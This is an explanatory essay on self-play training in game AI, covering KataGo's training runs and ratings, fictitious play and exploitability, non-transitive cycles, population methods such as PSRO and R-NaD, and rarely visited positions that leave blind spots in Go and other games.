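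The ablations account for a factor of 9 in the efficiency gain, leaving a factor of about 5. Wu attributes part of that remainder to infrastructure and implementation. KataGo also began with a small network and moved to larger ones during the run. By Wu's formula, one evaluation by the first network took about 1/24 as much computation as one by the last. Wu didn't run an ablation for this, so its share of the gain is unknown.

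The speed-up also depends on the playing strength at which it is measured. Writing for Jane Street, the trading firm where he worked, Wu estimated after a shorter first run that KataGo learned about 5 times as efficiently as Leela Zero up to at least strong professional level. In some early parts of training, the factor was almost 100.

### A plateau in the 2020 run

Wu's next run lasted from December 2019 to June 2020 and included 157 days of training. According to KataGo's record of its early runs, the new run passed the 2019 run's final strength after 12 to 14 days, and its method was 1.5 to 2 times as efficient as the earlier one. The table compares two network sizes trained on games from the same run, with ratings from matches at 1,200 visits per move.

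| Day of self-play | 20-block network | 40-block network |
|---|---:|---:|
| 47 | 1,346 | 1,406 |
| 78 | 1,455 | 1,554 |
| 117 | 1,529 | 1,687 |
| 145 | 1,539 | 1,690 |
| 150 | 1,577 | 1,788 |
| 157 | 1,645 | 1,919 |

Between days 78 and 117, the 40-block network gained 133 points, but over the next four weeks it gained only 3. Wu then cut its learning rate to less than a third and later halved it, and the network gained 229 points in under two weeks. The plateau was therefore not the limit of the network or the method. Wu had also started adding some data from outside the run after day 117, but according to KataGo's record, the late gains came from the learning rate changes.

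These late gains came partly from lowering the learning rate, which had been high enough to limit KataGo's strength. The developers can't get the same gain again without first raising the rate.

The table also shows that the larger network's lead grew from 60 points on day 47 to 158 on day 117, so the smaller one was benefiting less from the same games. (The final gap of 274 is less informative because Wu cut the larger network's learning rate by more.) But the larger, 40-block network takes about twice as long per visit. According to KataGo's training site, doubling the speed may be worth 150 to 250 points, so with equal thinking time the 158-point lead would have been small or nonexistent.

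### The public run, from 2020 to 2026

KataGo's public run began on November 28, 2020, and continued from the end of the previous run. Volunteers donate GPU time to play the training games. By November 16, 2026, 1,520 users had contributed 106 million games, about 25 times the number of games in the 2019 run, and the site had received 958 networks.

The run started with 40-block networks. A 60-block network was already in training, but Wu held it back at first. Under the username lightvector, he explained in *KataGo Distributed Training and new networks* that it wasn't yet strong enough to justify the extra computation. It replaced the 40-block networks in self-play in January 2022.

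In early 2023, the run moved to an 18-block network. Its nested blocks each contain smaller blocks, so the number isn't comparable with the earlier ones. The new network was about as strong as the 60-block one for the same number of visits, and faster. In the thread *KataGo Distributed Training and new networks*, a user called And reported testing a preliminary version against a 60-block network in late 2022. The new network lost 47–53 with one visit per move for each side, but won 67–33 with two visits against one. Another user, PC_Screen, tested the 18-block network against the strongest 40-block one with one second per move for each side. The 18-block network scored 65 out of 100, counting draws as half, which is a lead of about 108 Elo points. PC_Screen's own figure of 127 leaves out the draws. The margin of error is large with 100 games, but equal time is a fairer test than equal visits.

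A 28-block network followed in May 2024. It was about as slow as the old 60-block networks, but according to KataGo's site, it was expected to beat the 18-block networks even with equal thinking time.

In March 2026, a contributor called hzy released another 28-block network, trained with support from the company ZhiziGo. It had learned mostly from KataGo's existing public games, but with a new optimizer called Muon. An optimizer turns prediction errors into changes to the network's parameters, and according to KataGo's *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS* (2026), Muon trains "a lot faster" than the project's earlier ones. In April, hzy and ZhiziGo provided a much larger 40-block network, which the public run began to use for self-play. This network was still the highest-rated on KataGo's site in early July.

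The latest change replaced the convolutional design with a transformer, the type of network behind large language models. In a transformer, each point on the board can draw directly on information from any other point, whereas a convolutional network passes that information along layer by layer. KataGo released its first official version with transformer support on July 29, 2026, and added the first transformers to the public run on August 25. By mid-November, a transformer was the strongest network on the site. AI Sensei, a company that sells game reviews, also switched to it. In *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, the company describes much stronger analysis with the same number of visits and at nearly the same speed, but gives no match results.

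Better search also made KataGo stronger without new training. Wu, writing as lightvector in *KataGo 1.9.0 released!*, put the gain in one release at about 75 points with the same network. Since March 2022, KataGo has also recognized when different move orders lead to the same position, so it doesn't have to search that position separately each time. KataGo's *Graph Search and Other Improvements* attributes perhaps another 15 to 40 points to better settings in the same release.

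### What the public ratings can show

The public run has its own Elo scale, on which random play is zero. The top 40-block network was rated 13,227 before the 60-block network took over. In March 2026, the first network trained with Muon had a provisional rating 929 points higher, at 14,156, as Eelco de Groot reported in the forum thread *Article* (towforce and others, 2026).

That number isn't a reliable measure of progress. Wu explains that new games between old, weak networks can change the estimated gap between them, which shifts every rating above them. He trusts rating differences only between networks within about 300 points of each other, because larger differences are sums of many small steps rather than results of direct matches. The 2026 rating also came from too few games to be settled.

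KataGo's site gives two more warnings. The games use equal visits, which favors large, slow networks because they get more computing time. The ratings may also be slightly too high because the networks play only other KataGo networks. The developers include a variety of networks to avoid rock-paper-scissors effects, but that doesn't expose weaknesses that all the networks share, and the networks have learned from many of the same games.

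### Did the steps come from self-play or from its developers?

One possible reading of this history is that a plateau is specific to a particular set-up, and that KataGo got stronger each time people changed the method. The learning-rate cuts of 2020 fit this reading well, and so do the first transformers, which were already stronger than all earlier models when KataGo released them in July 2026. The public run only began to use transformers for self-play almost a month later, so their advantage can't have come from games that transformers had played in that run.

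Long training with a fixed method still mattered. The 40-block network of 2020 gained 281 points between days 47 and 117 without a change in size. hzy's March 2026 network depended on tens of millions of games that earlier networks had played, though a better optimizer can get more out of those games. To separate the effects of better methods and more games, a researcher could train a modern transformer on only the 4.2 million games of the 2019 run. If it came close to today's best networks, most of the later self-play would have been unnecessary.

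KataGo's gain in strength in late 2026 may also have come from an increase in the number of games volunteers contributed. In the week before July 8, 30 volunteers contributed 133,000 games. In the week before November 16, 62 volunteers contributed 408,000, about three times as many. The program also received a new kind of network, so its later progress can't be credited to the network alone. The run isn't pure self-play, since it has used some outside data and positions from known attacks.

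### Faster learning or a higher ceiling

A better method can make a program reach the same level sooner, or it can raise the level at which the program stops improving. If R(C) is the rating that the old method reaches with compute C, a method that is only *k* times as efficient gives:

R_new(C) = R_old(k · C)

If the old method levels off at 2,000, a new method that is only more efficient will too. Below that level, the new method is ahead at every compute budget, as a method with a higher ceiling might be. Wu's two-day ablations therefore don't show whether a change raised the ceiling or only improved efficiency. To find out, a researcher would have to run the old method until it stopped improving. Wu ended the 2019 run after 19 days, so nobody knows how strong its method could have become.

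Some of KataGo's changes probably mainly speed up training. The ownership target, for example, helps a network learn faster what it could learn from game results alone with enough games. Global pooling is more likely to raise the maximum strength, since it changes what a network of a given size can compute. In the ablations, its benefit was small at first and grew later. This could be because the version without it was approaching a lower maximum, or because whole-board judgment matters more among stronger players.

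Training on better games can make a network stronger even after it seems to have reached its limit. In the 2020 run, the 10-block network was rated −280 when a larger one replaced it in self-play, but a network of the same size reached 300 with extended training. A 15-block network that Wu trained in the same way reached 935, above the 908 of the 2019 run's final 20-block network.

The choice of positions matters too. KataGo's *Extra Networks* describes a network that its developers trained further on only 9×9 boards, for a few months on a couple of GPUs. The training included many positions that the main networks had misjudged. The developers released the network in October 2023 and consider it probably one of the strongest on 9×9, even compared with more recent networks, but it lost its skill on other board sizes. A small amount of well-chosen training evidently improved play on small boards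 more than additional training in the main run had.

KataGo's developers have improved its efficiency repeatedly, each time with a new idea. The main 2019 run used fewer GPUs and took three and a half days to pass a seven-day run from earlier that year. The 2020 run was up to twice as efficient as the main 2019 run, and Muon and transformers brought further gains. Each idea gives a one-time gain, since a program that already uses fast searches on most turns can't save that compute again. Several ideas came from outside the project. Facebook's researchers had used predictions of future moves in an earlier Go program, image recognition had layers similar to global pooling, and transformers came from language models.

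In September 2026, KataGo's developers still had ideas for making it stronger. They reported that training problems were probably still holding the transformers back, and that they were testing fixes.

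## Why beating past versions of oneself does not make a player hard to exploit

In self-play, each new checkpoint learns to beat the previous one. In rock-paper-scissors, a program could do this forever without becoming any harder to beat. Suppose the first checkpoint always picks rock. The second learns the best response, which is to always pick paper. The third always picks scissors, and the fourth goes back to rock. Each checkpoint after the first wins every game against the one before it, but they all have an exploitability of 1, the maximum.

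Smaller training steps don't stop the cycling. In *GARIP*, Savcı (2026) trained two rock-paper-scissors players that shifted their move probabilities a little at a time toward the best response to the other's current strategy. After 5,000 steps, their exploitabilities added up to 1.999 out of a possible 2.

### Learning from the average of the past

In every round of fictitious play, which George Brown introduced in 1951, each player picks the best response to the mix of moves that the other has played so far.

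Suppose both players start with rock and break ties between equally good moves in favour of rock, then paper. After one round the history is all rock, so both play paper. Against one rock and one paper, paper is still the best reply, because it wins once and draws once. They switch to scissors only in round 5, when the history holds three papers and one rock. The runs keep getting longer: one rock, three papers, five scissors, seven rocks, nine papers. The table shows how exploitable a player would be if it picked moves at random in the proportions played so far.

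| Rounds | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Exploitability of the mix |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 0.22 |
| 25 | 8 | 12 | 5 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 40 | 27 | 33 | 0.07 |

After 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors, the player's mix contains 40 rocks and 33 scissors, so an opponent who always plays paper would make a net gain of 7 games in 100 against it. Exploitability after t rounds is roughly 0.67/√t, so cutting it to a tenth takes 100 times as many rounds. Cloud, Wang and Kerr (2022), in *Anticipatory Fictitious Play*, show that the mix spirals slowly toward equal proportions. They sped this up by having each player also allow for the opponent's next best response, which makes exploitability fall as 1/t in this game.

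In 1951, Julia Robinson proved that fictitious play works in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many strategies. (In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss.) If the players have m and n strategies, the exploitabilities of their average strategies satisfy:

e₁(t) + e₂(t) → 0, at least as fast as a constant times t^(−1/(m+n−2))

Under this bound, each halving of exploitability in rock-paper-scissors could take 16 times as many rounds, although 4 times is enough in practice. In 1959, Samuel Karlin conjectured that this faster, square-root rate holds in all such games. *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono, 2026) proved that no single polynomial rate does. Each halving takes 16 times as many rounds in one of its games, which has 20 strategies per player, and 256 times as many in another, which has 76. *Zero-Sum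 Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point* (Moon, 2026) showed that in some games with many perfect strategies, the average strategy never settles on one of them. So a strategy that is still changing is not evidence that the player is still exploitable.

Robinson's theorem covers fictitious play in finite zero-sum games such as Go and chess, but AlphaZero trains differently. It plays against its latest network instead of a mix of all earlier ones, and it improves its play a little at a time instead of finding the exact best response that the theorem assumes. *Offline Fictitious Self-Play for Competitive Games* (2024) describes a later version of the theorem that allows approximate best responses, but only if the errors shrink to zero, which nobody can guarantee for a neural network.

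The theorem's guarantee of low exploitability is also limited to a player who picks one of their past strategies at random before each game. Developers normally release a single late checkpoint, which may be as exploitable as the player in round 100 who is certain to pick rock.

Finally, the number of strategies is enormous, because a strategy here is a complete plan that fixes a move for every position. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) counts more than 10^567 strategies that behave differently in tic-tac-toe alone, which makes Robinson's speed limit useless in practice. Neural versions of fictitious play avoid listing strategies by training one network to learn a best response and another to imitate the average of past responses, but this is slow even in tiny games. In matching pennies, where one player wants two coins to match and the other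 wants them to differ, exact fictitious play converged in 200 iterations, while the neural version in *Monte Carlo Neural Fictitious Self-Play* (2019) needed more than 3,000.

### A top rating with one terrible matchup

A player can lead the ratings while losing almost every game to one of the weakest opponents in the pool. For example, a hypothetical pool could contain a champion, a specialist and 19 ordinary players who are evenly matched with each other, with every pair playing equally often. The champion beats each ordinary player in 91% of games. The specialist loses to each of them in 91% of games but beats the champion in 95%.

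With the ordinary players rated 0, the Elo ratings that best fit these results are about +316 for the champion and −316 for the specialist. Under the Elo formula, that gap means the champion should beat the specialist 97% of the time, but it wins only 5%. The champion's exploitability is therefore at least 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. No opponent in the pool gains more than 0.82 against any player other than the champion, so the highest-rated player has the worst matchup.

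Without the specialist, the champion would be rated 400, so the terrible matchup lowers its rating by 84 points. If the pool had 199 ordinary players, the drop would be only about 10 points, which a developer would hardly notice.

Games among checkpoints of a single program can mislead in two ways. Suppose training cycles through three styles, each of which beats the previous one 76% of the time. If every checkpoint plays only its predecessor, the rating rises by 200 points with each checkpoint. After 30 checkpoints, the program seems to have gained 6,000 points but plays exactly as it did at the start. Matches between all the checkpoints would expose this cycle, but they would still miss the champion's weakness, because no checkpoint plays like the specialist.

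A pool of programs from many developers helps, but its ratings may shift when programs leave. In the mailing-list thread *CGOS source on github* (Yamashita, 2021), Rémi Coulom described reconnecting his program Crazy Stone to a public server where Go programs play each other. It was rated 3,618, while a version with the same network and hardware had been rated 4,065 three years earlier. Coulom suspected that the scale had shifted because an older generation of programs had left the server. Those programs had easily beaten the weakest entrant and easily lost to neural networks, which widened the rating gap between the two.

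The same thread contains direct evidence of non-transitivity. Coulom's program, searching only 15 visits per move, had beaten a strong version of Leela Zero twice, with nearly the same ladder each time. Wu wrote that because programs differ in how well they read ladders, the gap between programs A and C can be very different from the sum of the gaps between A and B and between B and C.

### Do the cycles disappear among strong players?

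In *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) proved that the results among any set of players split into a transitive part and a cyclic part. Differences in the players' ratings predict every result in the transitive part, while each player's wins and losses cancel out in the cyclic part.

For example, suppose A beats B by an average of 0.5 per game (counting a win as 1 and a loss as −1), B beats C by 0.5, and C beats A by 0.2. Each player's rating is its average result against all three players, counting 0 against itself. This gives 0.1 for A, 0 for B and −0.1 for C. The differences between ratings predict that A beats B by 0.1, B beats C by 0.1 and A beats C by 0.2. Subtracting these predictions from the actual results leaves a pure rock-paper-scissors cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 0.4.

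Self-play relies on the transitive part of a game, since it assumes that a player who beats the latest checkpoint is also better against everyone else. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that a player who seems inferior may belong to a cycle whose other members nobody has seen yet. They associate cycles mainly with games that have hidden information or simultaneous moves, and they don't claim that cycles ruin self-play in Go or chess, where it has worked well.

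Czarnecki and colleagues expect cycles to shrink as players get stronger. They compare a game to a spinning top whose height represents skill and whose width represents non-transitivity. The top is narrow at the bottom, where players lose to everyone, wide in the middle, and narrow again near perfect play.

"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that Go contains very long cycles of strategies at intermediate skill levels, in which each strategy beats the next and the last beats the first. Each player can encode an identification number in the order in which they place stones on their own half of the board. Both then look up the two numbers in an agreed table, which determines whether they play to win or resign. With the right table, these strategies can produce any pattern of results, including a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. They are absurd ways to play, so we can learn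 little about strong players from the proof.

The evidence for the narrow tip is experimental. For most games, Czarnecki and colleagues created about 1,000 players by varying the depth and randomness of search programs. They found the mixture of players that no single player could beat, set its members aside as a cluster and repeated the process with the rest. The clusters were largest at middling strength, but they tested Go only on 3×3 and 4×4 boards. *JiangJun* (2023) found the same shape in more than 10,000 human games of xiangqi (Chinese chess), with the strongest non-transitivity at middle ratings.

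If the account is right, it helps explain why plain self-play worked so well in Go and chess. In a simplified version of the model, a program is sure to keep improving if it trains against at least as many different strategies as there are at its own level. Only a few are needed near the highest skill level, and one is enough if the game has no cycles. A program that starts at a high level because it has a good search could therefore improve without a large population of opponents.

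Wang and colleagues' results in Go are hard to fit into the simplified model, in which players belong to levels and each player beats everyone on every lower level. KataGo beats amateurs, amateurs beat the adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo. All three would have to share a level, which would then range from below amateur play to superhuman play.

Defenders of the spinning top model could answer that superhuman play isn't the same as near-perfect play, and that KataGo may still be in the wide part. This is possible, but then the model can't be used to show that a particular program is hard to exploit, because nobody knows how far below the tip that program is. Defenders could also say that the model describes typical opponents, whereas Wang and colleagues trained theirs to beat one victim. Czarnecki and colleagues relax the strict levels in a second version of the model, where one whole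 cluster outranks another but individual upsets can happen. They also suspected that cycles would cause more problems for learning algorithms than for humans, and cited exploits that people had found in earlier game agents.

A perfect Go player, at the tip of the spinning top, can't lose to a weak specialist, because Go has no hidden information and perfect play requires no bluffing or random choices. A player just below the tip has no such protection. For example, an otherwise perfect player might resign whenever its opponent's first stone is on a corner point. Almost nobody opens there, so it would still have a top rating, but a beginner who knew the trick would win every game. The spinning top may well describe how cycles become rarer among ordinary strong players, but great strength alone doesn't limit how exploitable a player is.

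### Training methods that aim at exploitability

Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which DeepMind researchers introduced in 2017, keep a population of players. The method plays them all against each other, computes a mixture that no member can beat, trains a new player against that mixture and adds it to the population. In rock-paper-scissors, if the population starts with only rock, the first addition is paper. The unbeatable mixture is then all paper, so the next addition is scissors. The mixture becomes one third of each, and no new player can gain anything against it. PSRO gets there with three strategies, while fictitious play takes thousands of rounds. In a large game, however, each addition requires a full training run, and the mixture is safe only against players that training can produce.

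Balduzzi and colleagues tested several training methods in Colonel Blotto, where two players secretly divide 10 coins over three areas and the higher bid wins each area. The final player from plain self-play did worst. The best method trained each useful player only against those it already beat or tied, which made the population more varied. But the population of all the players self-play had produced slightly outperformed two of the PSRO methods, so part of self-play's weakness in Blotto came from discarding old strategies.

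DeepMind trained AlphaStar, its program for the video game StarCraft II, with a league of agents. According to Ding's *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the main agents trained against themselves and earlier members of the league. Main exploiters trained only to beat the main agents, while league exploiters looked for weaknesses in the league as a whole. The main agents then had to learn to beat the exploiters too. Training therefore includes a search for a best response, but that search lasts only as long as each exploiter trains.

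DeepNash, DeepMind's program for Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces, works without a population. It tries to stop the circling by holding the strategy π close to a reference strategy. In simplified form, each player maximizes:

average payoff − λ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

KL measures how far the strategy is from the reference, and λ sets the strength of the pull toward it. In rock-paper-scissors, the pull slightly corrects a player's drift toward paper, so the strategy spirals inward instead of circling. With a fixed reference, the spiral ends at a compromise between the reference and perfect play. DeepNash's method, R-NaD, therefore replaces the reference with the current strategy at intervals, which moves the compromise closer to perfect play each time. The last strategy itself converges, so developers don't need to keep an average of old ones.

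Savcı's method, GARIP, uses a running average of past strategies as the reference. Choosing a running average over a periodically replaced snapshot matters when the reference gets too old and pulls the player back toward bad strategies. In a small coin-collecting game, 10 of 40 runs collapsed into exploitable play when the snapshot was replaced every 200 steps. None collapsed with a running average of the same average age. With well-chosen settings, the two methods did equally well.

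### What trained exploiters found in other games

Savcı also compared five training methods on board games. After training, he froze each player and trained a new opponent to beat it. The table gives that opponent's win rate, so a lower number means the player is harder to exploit. Animal Shogi is shogi on a 3×4 board.

| Game | Plain self-play | Fictitious self-play | Fixed reference | Snapshot (R-NaD) | Running average (GARIP) |
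|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Connect Four | 79% | 86% | 76% | 44% | 43% |
| Othello | 94% | 86% | 92% | 67% | 55% |
| Animal Shogi | 25% | 58% | 87% | 52% | 43% |
| Hex (11×11) | 93% | 96% | 96% | 89% | 92% |

In Connect Four and Othello, the moving references helped a lot. In Animal Shogi, plain self-play was the hardest to exploit and won 59% of its games against GARIP and 67% against R-NaD. Savcı thinks this is because self-play doesn't cycle in this game, so the pull toward a reference only holds the player back. The exploiter's win rate against plain self-play fell from 52% to 28% during training in Animal Shogi, but stayed above 80% in Connect Four.

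The pattern fits the cycling explanation, but the test is weaker than it looks. Savcı infers cycling from exploitability that doesn't fall, which is nearly the same result that cycling is supposed to explain. A flat curve can also mean that the program isn't learning, which is how he interprets the one for Hex. Only one of the four games shows the falling curve. The players also used no search. The exploiters trained for only 400 updates, and a longer attack might have beaten the Animal Shogi player as well.

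Ding's study of Street Fighter II shows that a rating can reveal little about how exploitable an agent is. All agents played the same character, Ryu, and the exploiter trained until it stopped improving. The two numbers in each cell are for agents playing on the left and right of the screen.

| Training method | Best Elo rating | Exploiter's win rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Latest opponent only | 1,082 / 1,164 | 96% / 91% |
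| Latest opponent, one side learning more slowly | 1,080 / 919 | 96% / 90% |
| Fictitious self-play | 1,079 / 1,150 | 100% / 95% |
| PSRO | 1,262 / 1,517 | 97% / 88% |
| League with exploiters | 1,682 / 1,503 | 94% / 94% |

On the left side, the league's best agent was rated 600 points above the best agent that had trained only against its latest opponent, and the league had used about 14 times as many training steps. The exploiter still beat the league's agent 94% of the time, and it beat the weaker agent 96% of the time. People could also beat the agents fairly consistently by staying on the defensive and kicking low at the right moment.

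These agents were far from superhuman. The game's built-in computer opponent had ratings of 1,395 and 1,541, higher than most of theirs, so their large weaknesses are less surprising. Still, the study shows that a population that includes exploiters can climb far up the ratings and remain almost as easy for a new exploiter to beat.

Weaknesses can also be found without training an opponent. Samvelyan (2024), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, searched for game situations that the football agent TiZero handled badly. The search divided the pitch into 160 cells by ball position. It repeatedly altered situations and saved those in which another strategy would have done much better than TiZero. This maps weak spots across the whole pitch, whereas an exploiter can stop searching once it finds one way to win.

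## Positions that self-play seldom visits

A self-play program learns only from positions that its own games reach. Early in training, its policy spreads probability over many moves, so the games vary widely. Later, as the program improves, the policy concentrates on a few moves and the games become more alike. A program that wrongly rates a good move as bad may stop playing it before learning that it is good.

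### How a mistake can survive millions of games

The search rarely tries a strong move if the policy gives it a very low probability. When it does, the value network evaluates the resulting position, and if that evaluation is also wrong, the search drops the move. Training then keeps the move's probability low. Only the results of games that pass through the position could correct the value network directly, and the program doesn't play those games.

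If the network misjudges a position that self-play seldom visits, games with similar positions can still correct the error, because the network generalizes. The errors most likely to last are therefore in positions that look familiar but where different rules of thumb apply.

Lines that need several unlikely moves are much rarer. If a line depends on three moves that the program plays 1% of the time each, about one game in a million will follow it. AlphaGo Zero's three-day run of 4.9 million games would have reached it about five times, too few for a network to learn much from such noisy results.

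### What noise, temperature and random openings can reach

AlphaZero's exploration noise in Go falls mostly on a few random moves in each search. A particular move gets more than 5% of the noise in roughly one search in 60. Since noise has a weight of one quarter in the move probabilities, this raises the move's probability to at least 1.25%, which can lead the search to give it a few of its 800 visits. Those visits help if the value network correctly rates the resulting position as good, but much less if the move works only because of a second surprising move, since the program adds noise only at the root of the search tree.

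Temperature makes the program play some of its less favored moves, but usually only in the opening. In *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement*, Trudeau and Bowling (2023) counted how many different positions AlphaZero visited at each stage of its Connect Four games. The curve bent abruptly at move 10, where their program stopped varying its moves.

Developers could add more randomness throughout the game, but random blunders late in a game would make its result an even noisier training target. The value network would also learn to predict the results of a weaker player.

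KataGo varies its openings by drawing the first few moves from the policy, without search. It also sometimes branches from a game by playing a different move, or tries several random moves in an early position and continues with the one its network rates highest. But the opening moves still follow the policy's probabilities, and KataGo still uses its network's evaluation to choose among the random ones. AlphaZero learned Connect Four only slightly faster when Trudeau and Bowling added these methods.

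### A few common positions and a long tail of rare ones

Neumann and Gros counted how often each position occurred while their AlphaZero agents trained on Connect Four and Pentago. When they ranked the positions from most to least common, the frequencies followed a power law:

frequency of the position with rank n ∝ 1 / n^α

The exponent α was between about 0.8 and 1.0. At α = 1, the millionth most common position occurs a millionth as often as the most common one.

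A branching game produces roughly this pattern even with random play. If every position offers *b* moves and no two sequences lead to the same position, there are b^d positions after *d* moves, and each occurs in one game out of b^d. A position's rank by frequency is also roughly b^d, so its frequency is about one divided by its rank. The long tail therefore comes from the game's rules, though strategy changes the shape of the curve.

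Lower temperatures concentrate play further. When Neumann and Gros set the temperature below 0.05 in matches between trained agents, a small group of frequently repeated positions made up 75–90% of all positions visited.

The networks also learned common positions best. In Connect Four, their evaluations tended to be less accurate in rarer positions, even though these usually come later in the game and a solver needed far less time for them. A network can therefore judge a hard position more accurately than an easy one because it has seen the hard one more often.

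Neumann and Gros connect this to the scaling laws through a theory developed for language models. If a network learns tasks in order of frequency and a larger network can hold more tasks, a power law in the frequencies leads to a power law in performance. To test this, they changed the temperature in Connect Four matches, which altered both the frequency curve and how steeply strength grew with network size. The theory doesn't transfer directly. It predicts that error falls with network size N as 1/N^(α−1), where α is the exponent of the frequency power law. This requires α to be above 1, but the measured values were not. Neumann and Gros acknowledge that a full theory is still missing.

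They also found that agents' ratings in checkers and Oware (a board game in which players capture seeds) rose with network size up to a point and then fell. The agents had not reached perfect play, since Oware agents with other training settings achieved higher ratings.

Both games remove pieces from the board, so many different games end in the same few nearly empty positions, which become unusually common in the training data. Large Oware networks evaluated these endings more accurately than small networks did, but evaluated early positions less accurately. The largest network first improved on early positions and then got worse again late in training. The gain in endings is worth less than the loss in early positions, because search can solve most endings without the network's help, while the opening requires accurate evaluation.

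Neumann and Gros suspect that the network forgets early positions because the values of those positions keep changing as the program improves, while the results of endings stay fixed. The evidence is a correlation, and their analysis leaves out the majority of positions, which occurred only once. Removing late positions from the training data doesn't solve the problem.

### Blind spots in Go that needed no adversary

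Early Go networks had trouble with ladders. A strong player rarely plays out a ladder that fails, because each extra move increases the loss. Self-play games therefore contain few long ladders, and even fewer in which a stone on the far side of the board decides the outcome. Silver and colleagues noted that AlphaGo Zero learned ladders only much later in training, although they are among the first things human players learn. Another cause was that convolutional networks have difficulty following ladders across the board. KataGo's ladder inputs avoid much of this difficulty.

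The "flying dagger", named after the professional Mi Yuting, is a corner sequence that starts when a player invades under the opponent's corner stone. In *Flying dagger tesujis*, Wu, posting as lightvector (2021), thought it might be more complex than the most notorious older corner sequences and reported that some of its lines were very difficult or complete blind spots for programs trained without help. He found the surprising tactics with the help of a program trained specifically on the sequence. Programs can evidently play a popular opening often without learning all its side branches.

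The best-documented case is problem 120 of *Igo Hatsuyoron*, a Japanese collection of Go problems from 1713. The problem fills the whole board, and players have studied it for centuries. In its main line, a string of more than a dozen stones has only one liberty left. Normally the opponent would capture it, but here capturing at the wrong moment loses a larger race. In Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu calls ordinary Go programs "basically hopeless" at the problem because this formation is so rare.

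In 2019, Wu trained KataGo on the problem for a week on 28 GPUs, starting from the final network of its 19-day run. Writing for Jane Street, he describes the following set-up:

- About 70% of self-play games started from the problem, and the rest were ordinary games to preserve KataGo's general skill.
- Of the games on the problem, one in six started from its first position. The others started from positions in human solutions and in KataGo's own preferred lines.
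- KataGo never received the moves or evaluations that humans considered best.
- Wu set the komi in each starting position close to what KataGo considered fair, so that a one-point mistake could lose the game.

The week used 196 GPU-days, more than a third of the compute for the whole 19-day run. By the end, KataGo detected when a single liberty changed the result of a major fight. It rediscovered most of the surprising human tactics, including one especially strange move that it found only in the last few days. It also generated three new moves. Black won by 3 points in the best human line, but with the new moves, KataGo predicted that White would win by 1 or 2.

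The network's design stayed the same, so its original failure can't have been due to a limit on what such a network can represent. But Wu changed several things at once, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from the starting positions alone. He also gave KataGo positions from human analysis and didn't know whether it would have explored enough starting only from the first position.

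Even after this training, KataGo still misjudged some lines badly and sometimes needed tens of thousands of visits to find the right move. Volunteers continued the training for months. *Igo Hatsuyôron 120* (2021), an analysis of the problem, describes a different move order that apparently came up little in KataGo's training. In a series of self-play games starting from there, about half contained mistakes, and more visits didn't reliably reduce them.

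Wu attributes KataGo's errors with cyclic groups partly to the same lack of examples. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, KataGo's developers began adding hand-written positions with cyclic groups to its training in December 2022.

### Starting games from other positions

Wu chose positions that he knew were difficult. Trudeau and Bowling's method, Go-Exploit, doesn't require such knowledge. It keeps an archive of positions from earlier games or searches and starts many of its self-play games from positions picked at random from that archive.

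After 900 training steps on 9×9 Go, four versions of Go-Exploit won 64–67% of their games against AlphaZero, a lead of 100 to 120 rating points. In Connect Four, they won 59–64% after 600 steps. In 9×9 Go, Go-Exploit predicted results with an average squared error of 0.21 to 0.24, compared with 0.29 for AlphaZero, even in games that started from the empty board.

Broader coverage is only one possible reason for Go-Exploit's advantage over AlphaZero. Games that start in the middle are shorter, so Go-Exploit completed about twice as many for the same number of training positions. The extra independent results would help it learn even if it visited no new kinds of positions. Against outside opponents in 9×9 Go, AlphaZero eventually reached a similar win rate, so the main gain there was faster learning.

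A random sample also becomes less useful as the program improves, because the program already evaluates most positions well. Tsai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero*, instead choose positions that the program has misjudged. They measure a position's regret as the average of (V − z)² from that position to the end of the game, where V is the search's evaluation and z is the final result. An extra part of the network learns to recognize high-regret positions, including ones that came up only in the search. Half of all self-play games start from a small collection of the positions with the highest regret.

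Tsai and colleagues trained each method on the same number of positions and tested the final programs against established opponents. The table shows the programs' win rates.

| Game and opponent | AlphaZero | Go-Exploit | Regret-guided |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 9×9 Go, KataGo | 45.5% | 49.5% | 53.6% |
| 10×10 Othello, alpha-beta program | 51.7% | 52.9% | 57.8% |
| 11×11 Hex, MoHex | 83.6% | 89.2% | 91.1% |

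In matches against an earlier AlphaZero checkpoint, the regret-guided program averaged 77 rating points above AlphaZero. Go-Exploit finished below AlphaZero in these matches in both Go and Hex, but it did better than AlphaZero against KataGo and MoHex.

The researchers also continued training a strong 9×9 Go program that had already trained for about 1,060 GPU-hours. Another 100 hours of ordinary self-play raised its win rate against KataGo only from 69.3% to 70.2%, and Go-Exploit left it at 69.2%. The regret-guided method raised it to 78.2%. A program that has stopped improving under one choice of starting positions can therefore still improve substantially under another.

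In 9×9 Go, the average regret of positions in the collection fell from 0.66 when they entered to 0.30 when they left. Some of that drop would have happened without any learning, because the method selects positions after games in which the program's predictions were unusually inaccurate, and its predictions will usually be more accurate in the next game.

Regret can also miss errors that both sides share, because it compares the program's evaluations with the results of its own games. If both sides wrongly evaluate a group as safe, neither will attack it, so the group survives and the result seems to confirm the evaluation.

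### Teams of different players

Another way to visit more positions is to train players with different styles. In *Diversifying AI* (2023), Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues trained a team of AlphaZero chess players within a single network, with an extra input that specifies which player the network is acting as. One player tries only to win. The others also receive a bonus for placing their pieces differently from the most similar player on the team. The bonus disappears at a set level of difference and becomes a penalty beyond it, so that players don't adopt absurd styles just to be different.

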